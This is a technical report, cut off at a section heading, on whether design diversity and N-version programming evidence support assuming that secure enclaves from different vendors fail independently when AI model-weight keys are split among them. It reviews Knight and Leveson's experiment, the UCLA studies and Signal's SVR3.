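# Design diversity and N-version programming as evidence on whether secure enclaves from different vendors fail independently

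## Redundant designs, secure enclaves and the meaning of independent failure

Design diversity means building the redundant parts of a system to different designs, in the hope that a mistake in one will be absent from the others. Aircraft makers and railway signalling firms have used it for decades to guard against software errors. Security researchers now apply the idea to secrets, such as the key that decrypts an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They split the secret and keep each piece in a protected area of a different manufacturer's processor. An attacker who breaks one manufacturer's protection gets only one piece, which is useless alone.

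How much safety this adds depends on how often attackers break several manufacturers' designs at about the same time. Since the 1970s, safety engineers have studied the closely related question of how often versions of the same program fail together when separate teams write them.

### Why a spare copy does not help against a design mistake

Physical parts wear out at different moments. When the bearing in one pump fails, the bearing in an identical spare is probably still good, so the spare takes over. A design mistake is different, because every copy has it from the first day. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, put the consequence simply: if all the copies face the same demands, then a demand that triggers the fault makes all of them fail together. (A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.)

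The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the standard illustration. The rocket had two units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, it tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no higher than 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 did. The standby unit hit the error and shut down. The active unit did the same within one 72-millisecond data cycle, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection, and the rocket broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501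 Failure* (1996) traced the decision to shut down on any error to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, for which shutting down and switching to the spare is sensible.

The obvious remedy is a spare with a different design. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, trace the idea back to the 19th century and Dionysius Lardner's discussion of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. For modern software, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis introduced it in 1977 under the name N-version programming. It works like this:

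- Someone writes a single specification, which fixes what the program must do, its data formats, and the points at which the programs will compare results.
- Two or more teams each write a complete program (a version) from that specification, without contact with one another.
- The versions run together on the same inputs, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer.

Chen and Avižienis conjectured that separate programming efforts would greatly reduce the chance of the same fault appearing in two versions of a program. The system that controls rail traffic at Rome's Termini station uses this approach. Three processing sections vote on each decision, a hardware device disconnects any failed section, and different teams wrote the application software in different languages. The Airbus A320 uses comparison rather than voting. Each of its flight control computers runs two differently designed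 programs and cuts off its own output when they disagree. Two manufacturers supply the computers for the pitch axis, so the aircraft carries four different pitch control programs.

### Faults, failures and independence

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a mistake in a design, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that the fault causes on some input or under some attack. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure, as the number conversion did on Ariane 4. These terms also apply fairly easily to security. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external one, such as an attack, harm the system. A flaw in a processor's protection is therefore a fault, and the theft of a secret through that flaw is a failure.

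A coincident failure occurs when two or more components fail on the same input or in the same period, whatever the reason. A common cause is a single fault, dependency or event that makes several components fail together. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, notes in its definition of common cause failures that they make redundancy less effective. Coincident failures can also happen without a common cause, either by chance or because two teams made different mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem. An engineer who removes every shared part from a system therefore removes the common causes that come from sharing, but may still see coincident failures.

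Two components fail independently, in the statistical sense, when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The probability of both failing is then the product of the separate probabilities:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If each component fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in 1,000,000.

That multiplication is valuable because a failure rate of one in a million is very hard to establish by testing alone. Littlewood and colleagues give figures for a system that acts on demand. To be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, a tester has to see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For once in 10,000, the number is 46,000. By the same arithmetic, once in 1,000,000 takes about 4.6 million. If independence held, a few thousand failure-free tests of each of two versions would be enough to support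 a combined rate of roughly one in a million.

The product of the two failure rates is also sensitive to even a small share of common failures. Suppose that each version still fails once in 1,000 demands, but that one in every hundred of those failures has a cause that makes both versions fail. That cause alone brings both down once in 100,000 demands, ten times as often as independence would predict.

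Some of the confusion in this field comes from using the word "independent" in two senses. Two teams work independently if they do not talk to each other, while two programs fail independently if the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Early advocates of N-version programming tended to assume that programs written by independent teams would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and rejected it.

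### What a trusted execution environment protects

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor (the software that runs customers' virtual machines) can read and change everything in a customer's memory, and so can anyone who controls it, whether the cloud company, a rogue employee or an intruder. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is processor hardware and firmware that prevents this. An enclave is an isolated program inside a TEE, and this report also uses the word for protected virtual machines. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. In AMD's design, the hardware also detects attempts to swap the enclave's memory pages or replay old data (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

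This shortens the list of parties to trust, but it does not empty it. The user still has to trust:

- the chip maker, including its silicon, its firmware and its handling of the master keys
- whoever has physical possession of the machine, since someone with the right equipment can tap the memory bus or disturb the chip's voltage
- the program inside the enclave, which may have bugs of its own

Side channels are another gap. An attacker who shares the processor can sometimes infer secrets from timing or cache traces, and vendors generally don't promise to stop such attacks.

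A remote user also needs to know that the enclave is real, which they can check through attestation. *SoK*, a survey of TEE designs by Li, Yang and colleagues, reports that attestation works in much the same way on most TEEs. The enclave or its owner requests a report from a trusted component, usually in the processor or its firmware. That component computes a cryptographic hash of the enclave's initial code, adds details of the hardware and its configuration, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the one they expected before sending anything secret.

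Attestation proves which code the enclave loaded, but not that the code is correct. A program with a back door still gets a valid report of its hash. Attestation also depends on the signing key staying secret. Researchers have extracted the root secret behind attestation from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, which allowed them to forge reports for those processors.

Six TEEs are relevant here. Intel's SGX protects one part of a single program, while Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect whole virtual machines. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Nitro Enclaves, which sources classify differently. Li and colleagues exclude it from their survey as a TEE implemented entirely in software, while *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, from the security blog Unmitigated Risk, describes it as isolation on Amazon's custom hardware. Either way, Amazon both designs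 the system and runs the data centre, so Nitro users must still trust the cloud operator. The sixth is the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell GPUs, which have their own attestation. It matters for AI because large models do most of their computing on GPUs.

An AI company would naturally store its model's weights in encrypted form and release the decryption key only to an enclave that passes attestation. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, describes this kind of key release in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). It considers that the technology makes attacks harder but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It also points out that none of the Intel, AMD or Arm platforms had undergone a Common Criteria evaluation, the usual international security certification. If one enclave is not enough, a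 natural response is to require several.

### Splitting a key between enclaves

Giving each of three TEEs a full copy of the key would make the key less secure, since a thief could attack the weakest TEE. The owner has to split the key instead. In a k-of-n threshold scheme, the owner turns the secret into n shares. Any k shares are enough to rebuild the secret, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

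The standard method is Adi Shamir's secret sharing. In the 2-of-3 case, the owner treats the key as a number, draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height, and gives each of three TEEs a different point on the line, away from the axis. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. One point doesn't determine the key, because a line through it can cross the axis at any height. Real implementations do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes every key equally likely to someone who holds only one point. For 3-of-3, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

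A model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but the key that encrypts them is only a few dozen bytes, so only the key needs splitting. One share might go to an Intel enclave, one to an AMD enclave and one to an Amazon Nitro enclave. The messaging service Signal already splits users' recovery secrets across enclaves from these three vendors in its SVR3 system. The enclaves that hold one share form a trust domain, and the owner intends that an attacker would have to break into each domain separately.

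Splitting the key protects it only while it is in pieces. A machine that runs the model in the ordinary way needs the decrypted weights, so an attacker who breaks into that machine can take them no matter how carefully the owner split the key.

### Votes and shares

A majority vote of three versions fails when two versions fail, just as a 2-of-3 secret leaks when an attacker breaks two TEEs. This similarity is why results about N-version programming look relevant to enclaves. A 3-of-3 secret leaks only when the attacker breaks all three TEEs. It resembles a reactor protection system with several separate channels, any of which can shut the reactor down, so that the system fails only if every channel does.

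The match between software versions and key shares is imperfect. If two versions give different wrong answers, there may be no majority, and the system can detect the problem, but two stolen shares can always be combined. Versions also have to fail on the same input to defeat a vote, whereas a thief can take one share in March and another in June. Owners can limit this by rekeying, which replaces all the shares at intervals so that shares stolen earlier become useless. Two enclaves then fail together only if the thief takes both shares within one rekeying period. Rekeying does not fix a vulnerability that is still open, so the thief can use it again to steal the new share.

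The choice of threshold also trades security against availability. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker breaks each TEE with probability 1 in 1,000 per rekeying period, that each TEE is out of service 1% of the time, and that all these events are independent.

| Where the key is | Attacker must break | Chance of exposure per period | Owner has no key when | Share of time without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
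| Whole, in one TEE | that one | 1 in 1,000 | that one is down | 1% |
| Split 2-of-3 | any two | about 3 in 1,000,000 | any two are down | about 0.03% |
| Split 3-of-3 | all three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | any one is down | about 3% |

On these numbers, 3-of-3 is far better at keeping the secret but about a hundred times worse at keeping it available, worse even than a single TEE. TEEs don't protect availability, because the hypervisor can stop an enclave at any time, as Asad and colleagues note of AMD's. Under 3-of-3, any one of the three cloud operators can therefore lock the owner out, and permanently losing one share means permanently losing the key. Keeping several enclaves with the same share in each trust domain protects against ordinary crashes, but not against a flaw that forces one vendor's customers to take every machine of that type out of service, which is the Ariane problem again.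 An offline backup of the key would protect against such a flaw, but the backup could itself be stolen.

The exposure column looks attractive, but every row after the first comes from multiplying, which assumes independence. Designers of these systems do not usually claim independence explicitly. In *Teedao*, a design for spreading secrets over different vendors' TEEs, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) assume that each type of TEE takes a distinct exploit to break, and that the attacker never holds more TEEs at once than the threshold allows. The first assumption could be true and the second false, because an attacker may have two exploits. A difference between two designs does not by itself give the probability of that happening. The rest of this report examines what separate design alone shows about how often the designs fail together.

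## The case that separate designs fail separately

Algirdas Avižienis, who led the work on N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), thought engineers had to work to make versions fail independently, and that hiring separate teams was not enough. If the same mistake appears in two versions, something caused it to appear in both, and a project that finds the cause can remove it. The designers who split secrets across TEEs argue more simply that Intel, AMD and Amazon built their products separately and in different ways, so a technique that breaks one of them should be useless against the others.

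### Closing the routes between teams

Avižienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, calls such a route a "fault leak". A casual conversation between programmers can be one. So can a flaw in a manual that both teams read, or a bug in a compiler that both teams use. The UCLA process tried to block as many of these as possible, and its rules grew stricter with experience. Avižienis, in *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance*, written five years later, sets out the mature version:

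- Programming teams work in widely separated offices and on different host machines, and they may not discuss technical work with each other.
- A separate coordinating team writes the final specification and answers all questions about it. Depending on the question, it replies to one team or to all of them.
- The project keeps a record of these exchanges. If a similar fault later turns up in two versions, the coordinators can search the record for the leak and add a rule against it.

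The specification needs the most care because every team reads it, so an ambiguity or omission can lead teams that have never met to make the same mistake. Avižienis called it the "hard core" of N-version programming. He wanted it to state completely what the program must do and leave out how to do it, since any hint about how steers every team to the same approach.

The project can also require the teams to differ, which is called forced diversity. Avižienis lists algorithms, programming languages, development tools, testing methods and even the programmers' training as things to vary. He conjectured that this makes two versions less likely to contain faults that produce the same wrong answer. He also conjectured that if two versions do contain related faults, the differences between the programs may make their wrong answers differ, so that they do not form a majority in the vote. This second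 benefit does not apply to shares of a secret.

Other parts of his position apply better to enclaves. He thought design diversity worked for hardware as well as software, and that it also protected against sabotage. Someone might hide a back door in one version, but would find it much harder to hide copies in most of them undetected. By the same reasoning, a back door in one chip maker's firmware would expose only the share on that maker's chips.

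By 1990 Avižienis could cite train switching systems and the flight control computers on the Boeing 737-300 and the Airbus A310 and A320 as practical uses of diverse designs. These examples show that engineers in cautious industries accepted the method, but they don't include figures on how often the versions failed together.

### The UCLA experiments

Avižienis's group ran five studies between 1975 and the late 1980s. It used the first two, which produced 27 and 16 programs, mainly to work out the method. In the third, programmers wrote 18 versions of an airport scheduling program from three specifications, one in a formal algebraic language, one in a semi-formal design language and one in English.

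These early programs were not very reliable. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* compiles the published results, and in the airport study the average version failed on 27% of 100 test inputs. Groups of three versions failed on 20%. If the versions had failed independently, a majority vote of three would have gone wrong on about 18% of inputs. If they had all failed on the same inputs, the figure would have been 27%. The result is fairly close to independence, but a test with 100 inputs and programs this poor cannot show much about coincident failures in software that fails once in a thousand demands. The inputs also may not have been typical.

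After contributing five versions to a larger NASA study, the group ran the experiment that its members cite most. Six teams of two wrote an automatic landing program for an airliner from a 64-page specification. Each team used a different language: Pascal, C, Ada, Modula-2, Prolog or T. The programmers were students, but UCLA paid them to work full-time for 12 weeks over the summer.

The teams removed 82 faults before the programs passed their acceptance tests, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Later testing found five more faults, including another identical pair, and code inspection found six more, all different. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, attributes the two shared faults to procedural slips: part of the text was illegible, and someone had failed to act on a change to the specification. Both are fault leaks of the kind Avižienis had in mind,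 and the researchers changed the process to prevent them.

In *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm*, Lyu and He (1993) then tried the revised process on the same landing problem, with a revised specification and 40 students in 15 teams. According to Bishop, no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. He counts two similar faults across the 12 versions he covers, each in no more than two versions. Seven of the 12 versions had no known faults after a first acceptance test, and 11 had none after a second. The specification also seems to have been much clearer, since teams asked an average of 11 questions each, compared with 150 in the NASA study.

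Another experiment, separate from UCLA's landing programs, gives the view some support. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 versions with 61 distinct faults, of which seven were similar across versions. Most of the seven were trivial and would easily have been caught by proper testing, though one or more appeared in as many as 14 components. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

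John Kelly, a former student of Avižienis, concluded in 1989 that the central assumption of design diversity can hold if teams follow a "best practice" process. He took the assumption to be that independent development keeps similar errors to a minimum, and the experiments support him on that reading. Identical faults were rare in the landing programs and had identifiable causes, which the next attempt avoided.

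The experiments do not establish the stronger claim that the versions failed independently, because they counted faults, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson object that the published UCLA work contains no statistical test of independence. One identical pair turned up among 82 faults found before acceptance, and another among only five found by later testing. That is a little worrying, because the faults that survive testing are the ones that matter in service, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Much of the improvement in the follow-up may reflect better testing, which left fewer faults of any kind to share.

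Reasoning about fault leaks has a more general problem. A defender of the method can treat every shared fault as proof that some rule was missing, and then no result counts against the method. Avižienis came close to this when he dismissed Knight and Leveson's experiment as a measure of their "casual programming process" and classroom programmers. But the revised process did do better when Lyu and He tried it. Avižienis was also more careful than some of his critics suggest, and was still calling his main claims conjectures in 1995.

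### Mixed hardware as a substitute for separate organisations

The security version of the argument started from the difficulty of finding separate parties to run a cryptographic system. Many such systems are secure as long as an attacker corrupts no more than a certain number of the parties running them, so someone has to find several willing parties that do not control each other. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) found that organisations had done this slowly and at high expense. Meta, for example, reported that its system for measuring advertising initially took months to set up with each new advertiser.

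Dauterman and colleagues' proposal lets one developer set up the whole system by running the application in several trust domains, each inside a TEE. Users use attestation to check that every domain is running the published code, and a log that nobody can edit records each update. If all the domains used Intel SGX, one SGX exploit would defeat the entire system. Dauterman and colleagues considered such an exploit plausible given the record of attacks on SGX, so they recommended a different type of secure hardware for each domain.

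The proposal makes a good case that a single type of TEE is a single point of attack, but it does not estimate how much safer several types would be. Mixing hardware is meant to minimise the chance that one exploit breaks everything, though by the proposal's own account designers must settle for "some approximation of independence". The proposal also identifies a limit that later designs run into. Few companies make secure hardware, so a system with many trust domains will have to use some types more than once, and domains that share a type may be compromised together. The proposal does not protect against bugs in the application itself, which is the same in every domain.

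### How Signal's system works

Three of the four people behind that proposal went on to build a real system with Signal, called SVR3 (Secure Value Recovery 3). *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it lets a user who has lost their phone recover a secret key with a PIN. PINs are short enough for a computer to try every possibility, so the system has to limit the number of guesses, even when the person guessing controls the servers.

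Signal's earlier systems relied on one type of secure hardware to enforce the limit. SVR3 uses three trust domains: Intel SGX on Microsoft's Azure cloud, AMD SEV-SNP on Google Cloud, and Nitro on Amazon's AWS. Recovery works roughly as follows:

1. When the user makes a backup, each domain creates a new key for that user and keeps it in enclave memory.
2. To recover the secret, the user's app checks each domain's attestation and sends it a disguised form of the PIN.
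3. Each domain uses its key to compute a response, without learning the PIN or whether it was right. It also counts the request, and deletes the key once the count reaches a fixed limit.
4. The app combines the three responses and recovers the secret.

This is a 3-of-3 scheme, so an attacker who has broken only two domains still needs the third to answer every guess. If the limit is *u* requests, the attacker gets at most *u* guesses before the key is gone. (In a 2-of-3 version with one broken domain, the general formula allows 1.5*u*, because the attacker could spread the requests over different pairs.) Breaking all three removes the limit, but the attacker still has to try the possible PINs.

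Connell and colleagues prove that the cryptography enforces this limit as long as at least one domain stays secure. They also make each domain harder to break. The program reads memory in a pattern that does not depend on the user's secret, which defeats one family of side channels. Each production domain has seven servers, and an attacker who physically restores old memory contents on two of them gains no extra guesses.

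But they offer no protection within a domain against attacks that exploit speculative execution (work a processor does before it knows whether the work is needed) or measure power use. Such attacks have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs. If one succeeds, the user's safety depends on at least one of the other two domains remaining intact.

At this point in the proof, Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to find and exploit vulnerabilities in more than the tolerated number of domains between one rekeying and the next. They reason that vendors patch many vulnerabilities quickly, so exploits for all three types would have to be available at about the same time. This seems reasonable, but it depends on how often periods of exposure overlap, which they do not measure.

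Their choice of threshold suggests they were not relying on very strong independence. They discuss a version that tolerates only one broken domain, but say it would require most cloud operators to be honest and the enclaves to have no future remotely exploitable vulnerabilities, which they weren't willing to assume. Signal is similarly cautious, stating in its code repository that it would rather discard every secret in the system than expose one.

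SVR3 is sometimes cited as proof that the approach works in practice, but Signal was still rolling out the full system in July 2024. Part of it had reached millions of users by then, on servers with capacity for more than 500 million. The method the servers use to keep their copies of the data consistent was already in production, but Signal's previous system also used it, in a single trust domain. The 2024 figures therefore do not show how many people have a secret split across all three vendors in late 2026. Even a complete rollout would mainly show that the system is practical and cheap, at about a quarter of a cent per user per year.

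### TeeDAO and the record of attacks

Xu and colleagues want to protect services that run for years, such as databases and cryptocurrency wallets. In TeeDAO, a committee of servers with different TEEs holds the shares. When a vendor announces a vulnerability, the committee removes the affected machines and rekeys. This helps only if the attacker has not already collected enough shares, which is why the assumption that different TEEs require different exploits is important.

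Xu and colleagues support that assumption with the history of published attacks. Researchers have broken SGX with software attacks, speculative execution and side channels, while their attacks on AMD's SEV family have targeted weaknesses in its memory encryption and integrity protection. Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast to different isolation mechanisms, hardware interfaces and security assumptions, and infer that mixing TEEs reduces correlated failures.

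This is better evidence than the mere fact that the vendors are different companies. It is plausible, given this evidence, that someone with a working SGX exploit usually has to start again on an AMD machine. But the published record partly reflects which techniques researchers chose to try on which chips, and some attacks work on several vendors' TEEs. A list of attack types also doesn't show how often two TEEs had usable vulnerabilities at the same time.

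TeeDAO's threshold can also be too low to protect the secret from an exploit against a single type of TEE. The design has 3*t* + 1 machines and assumes that the attacker never controls more than *t* of them, since *t* + 1 shares are enough to rebuild the secret. The prototype supports three types of TEE: Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. If a committee uses only those three and each machine holds one share, at least *t* + 1 machines must have the same type, however the operator divides them up. A committee of 61, for instance, tolerates 20 compromised machines, but at least 21 must have the same type of TEE. One exploit that worked on all of those would give the attacker enough shares to rebuild the secret.

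So even if every type needed its own exploit, as Xu and colleagues assume, a single exploit could still leak the secret. A fourth type would make it possible to avoid this. Running different versions of the same TEE might also help, if the exploit affected only some of them. Dauterman and colleagues warned about this shortage of vendors, and it affects even a fairly small committee.

### Why processors might do better than programs

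The best reason to expect TEEs to fail more independently than the programs in the software experiments is that the TEE vendors did not work from a common specification. In the experiments, every team read the same document, or at least documents that described the same program, and many of the faults that survived testing came from those documents. Bishop reports that in a German experiment with software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, specification faults made up only 12 of all 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another reactor project, with experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland, every fault found by comparing the finished programs came from the specification, and two of those faults were common to two versions.

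N-version programming is hard to do without a shared specification, because the voter has to compare the versions' answers. Avižienis himself warned that specifying too many comparison points limits diversity. Enclaves that hold shares do not have this constraint. Nobody compares the internal workings of SGX with those of SEV-SNP, and in SVR3 the domains do not communicate with each other. Intel can isolate part of a program while AMD isolates a whole virtual machine, and the threshold scheme works just as well. The designs can therefore differ far more than two versions of a landing program.

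There is some reason not to put too much weight on the specification alone. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N version programming* (2026) notes that people often suggest a shared specification as a major source of common mistakes, but its author knows of no published study on the question. Bishop's figures trace particular faults to ambiguous or incomplete documents, but they don't show how many shared faults would have remained if each team had worked from a good document of its own. Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers' mistakes rather than the specification for the coincident failures in their experiment.

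No one isolated the vendors in the way Avižienis required. Chip engineers change employers and read the same research, and no coordinating team tracks what passes between them. The vendors' enclaves also have to do much the same job, since SVR3 requires each one to prove what code it is running, encrypt its memory and keep all other software out of that memory. If those tasks are difficult for any designer, two companies could get them wrong in similar places without having seen the same document.

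## The case that separate teams make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson suspected that keeping programmers apart would not be enough to make their mistakes independent. They argued that people working on a difficult intellectual problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as the boundary between one case and the next, even if they never speak to each other. If they are right, teams will still share some mistakes even when a project isolates them completely, as Avižienis recommended.

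Earlier experiments could not settle whether separate teams make the same mistakes. In two of them, the researchers compared a pair of programs and counted both as correct whenever they agreed, which hides any mistake they share. Knight and Leveson therefore designed an experiment around a statistical test of independence. They presented the results at a conference in July 1985 and published them in full in January 1986.

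### The launch interceptor programs

The programmers wrote the decision procedure for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points, representing radar echoes, and a set of parameters. It checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the 15 answers with ANDs and ORs, following a table in the input, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

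Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier three-version study of the same problem. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered questions by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. The students could consult any textbook or mathematician, because two companies working separately might also use the same books. They spent an average of about 48 hours each on the work.

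Each student had 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all the programs.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same one million random inputs. They compared the outputs with those of a "gold" program from the earlier study, which had already been through several million test cases. For each input, a program produces a launch decision and 240 intermediate values, all true or false. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of these 241 results was wrong or the program crashed, so a program could make the right launch decision and still fail. They thought of each input as an unusual event on the radar. At one such event every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

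Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Most did better than their programmers had predicted in a questionnaire. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, and four on 242. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

### Testing for independence

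Some of these coincidences would have happened by luck, so the test has to establish how many luck would produce. Write *p*₁ for the probability that the first version fails on a random input, *p*₂ for the second, and so on up to *p*₂₇. If the versions fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is the product of their chances of success:

P(none) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

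The chance that exactly one fails is a sum of 27 terms. Each term takes the product above and replaces one version's chance of success with its chance of failure:

P(one) = P(none) × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]

Everything else is a coincident failure:

P(more than one) = 1 − P(none) − P(one)

Knight and Leveson estimated each *p* from the number of times that version failed in the million runs. They did not print the expected number of coincident failures, but The Shape of Code puts it at 127, and the published failure counts give the same figure. The full comparison looks like this:

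| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 981,200 | 983,539 |
| Exactly one | about 18,700 | 15,206 |
| Two or more | about 127 | 1,255 |

Both columns contain the same total number of failures, about 19,000. In the real data they fall on fewer inputs and bunch together there.

The last step is to ask whether luck could explain the gap between 127 and 1,255. Under independence, the number of coincident failures in *n* inputs follows a binomial distribution, which for large *n* is close to a normal curve. The test statistic *z* measures how many standard deviations the observed number, *K*, lies above the expected one:

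*z* = (*K* − *n*P) / √(*n*P(1 − P)), where P is P(more than one)

The standard deviation is about 11, and Knight and Leveson report a *z* of 100.51. A *z* above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The normal curve is a poor approximation when probabilities are this close to zero, but The Shape of Code points out that 100.51 is so far above 2.33 that this doesn't matter.

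The versions failed together about ten times as often as expected if their failures were independent. This ratio is a better guide to the size of the effect than the *z* of 100, which is sometimes quoted for that purpose. The *z* measures the strength of the evidence against independence, and it would have been higher if more inputs had been run.

The factor of ten is an average over very different pairs. Knight and Leveson reported joint failures for each pair of Virginia and Irvine programs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be about 0.3. Version 24 failed on 260 inputs, but no Virginia program failed on any of them. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, when chance would give about 11.

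This spread makes the result hard to apply to secure hardware. The owner of a split key picks two or three particular vendors, and an average over many possible pairs would be a poor guide to the pair in use. If every pair of TEEs failed together ten times as often as independent TEEs would, the 2-of-3 example in the first section would go from about 3 exposures in a million to about 30, still far better than 1 in 1,000 for a single TEE. If one pair behaved like versions 8 and 20, almost all the benefit of splitting the key would disappear.

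The figures for pairs also show that every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. This rules out the explanation that students picked up the same bad habits from the same lectures, which would have made the shared faults cluster within each university.

### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, counting a fault once for each program it appeared in. Some were ordinary slips, such as a wrong index in a function call that made one program use the vertical coordinate of the wrong point. That error caused only 1,297 failures in a million, which helps explain how the program passed 200 tests.

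The shared faults were generally more obscure. Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Cosines are quicker to calculate, and in exact arithmetic two angles between 0 and 180 degrees are equal whenever their cosines are. But Knight and Leveson had given every student a function that compares numbers only to limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences wouldn't count as failures. Near 0 and 180 degrees, the cosine hardly changes as the angle does. The cosines of 179.9 and 180 degrees differ by less than two parts in a million, so the function may treat them as equal when it would have told the angles apart. The four programs gave wrong answers in such cases.

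Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points between the lines to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at one end of the row and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer checked for 0 degrees but forgot to check for 180.

Both cases show that faults and failures correspond only loosely. The cosine fault made individual programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. Eight is still far more than chance would produce, since four programs failing independently at those rates would be expected to coincide less than once in three tests of a million inputs each. The 180-degree fault caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the rest of each program used different methods,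 but whenever the second failed, so did the first. Neither result could have been predicted from a count of identical faults, which is what the UCLA group mostly published.

About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson found this surprisingly high and offered two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Or programmers may also make many unique mistakes, but compilers and testing catch most of those and leave the shared ones. The second explanation is more worrying for a finished product, because ordinary quality control would then increase the proportion of faults that are shared.

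*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later and fuller study of the faults, found that some programs failed together because their programmers had made equivalent logical errors, as one would expect. Other programs failed together although their errors were apparently different, and some of those errors were even in unrelated parts of the programs. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that certain special inputs cause difficulty at several points in the solution. They proposed a formal model of this effect, which belongs with the theory of difficult inputs discussed later.

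Bishop's count of the same faults supports the same conclusion. He lists eight faults that appeared in more than one program, none of them in more than four of the 27. But at least five programs failed together on 119 inputs, so by his figures no single repeated fault can explain all the failures on any of those inputs. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* examines a different set of 20 programs and also finds that conceptually unrelated errors can contribute to coincident failures.

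*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes work by Knight and Paul Ammann that mapped the failing inputs for individual faults in these programs. They varied two of the input numbers, held the rest fixed and marked the points where the program went wrong. The failing inputs formed solid patches, with no correct answers inside them at the resolution they used. The patches varied enormously in size. They could map one fault with grid points 0.2 units apart, but another needed a spacing of 0.000001. Random testing will almost never land in a patch as small as the second. Two programs fail together wherever their patches overlap, even if the mistakes in their code are different.

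### Was the specification to blame?

Knight and Leveson considered and rejected the explanation that a confusing specification caused the shared faults. If it had, the result would have challenged Avižienis's position much less, because he had always said that the specification was the weak point. The specification had already been used in one experiment, and in their opinion none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or omission in it. They attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the 180-degree fault to a poor understanding of geometry.

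That verdict now looks slightly too confident. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers and again rejected independence, but they also found an ambiguity in two of the 15 conditions. The specification leaves unclear whether a program should compare the angle inside three points or the one that completes the circle. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic but can give different answers in borderline cases under the limited-precision comparison. This doesn't show that the ambiguity caused any of the failures in the students' programs, but it does mean that the experimenters were partly responsible for the difficulty of borderline angles, which is closely related to the cosine fault. The specification can't be blamed for programmers forgetting that three points at 180 degrees form a line.

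### The dispute over the experiment

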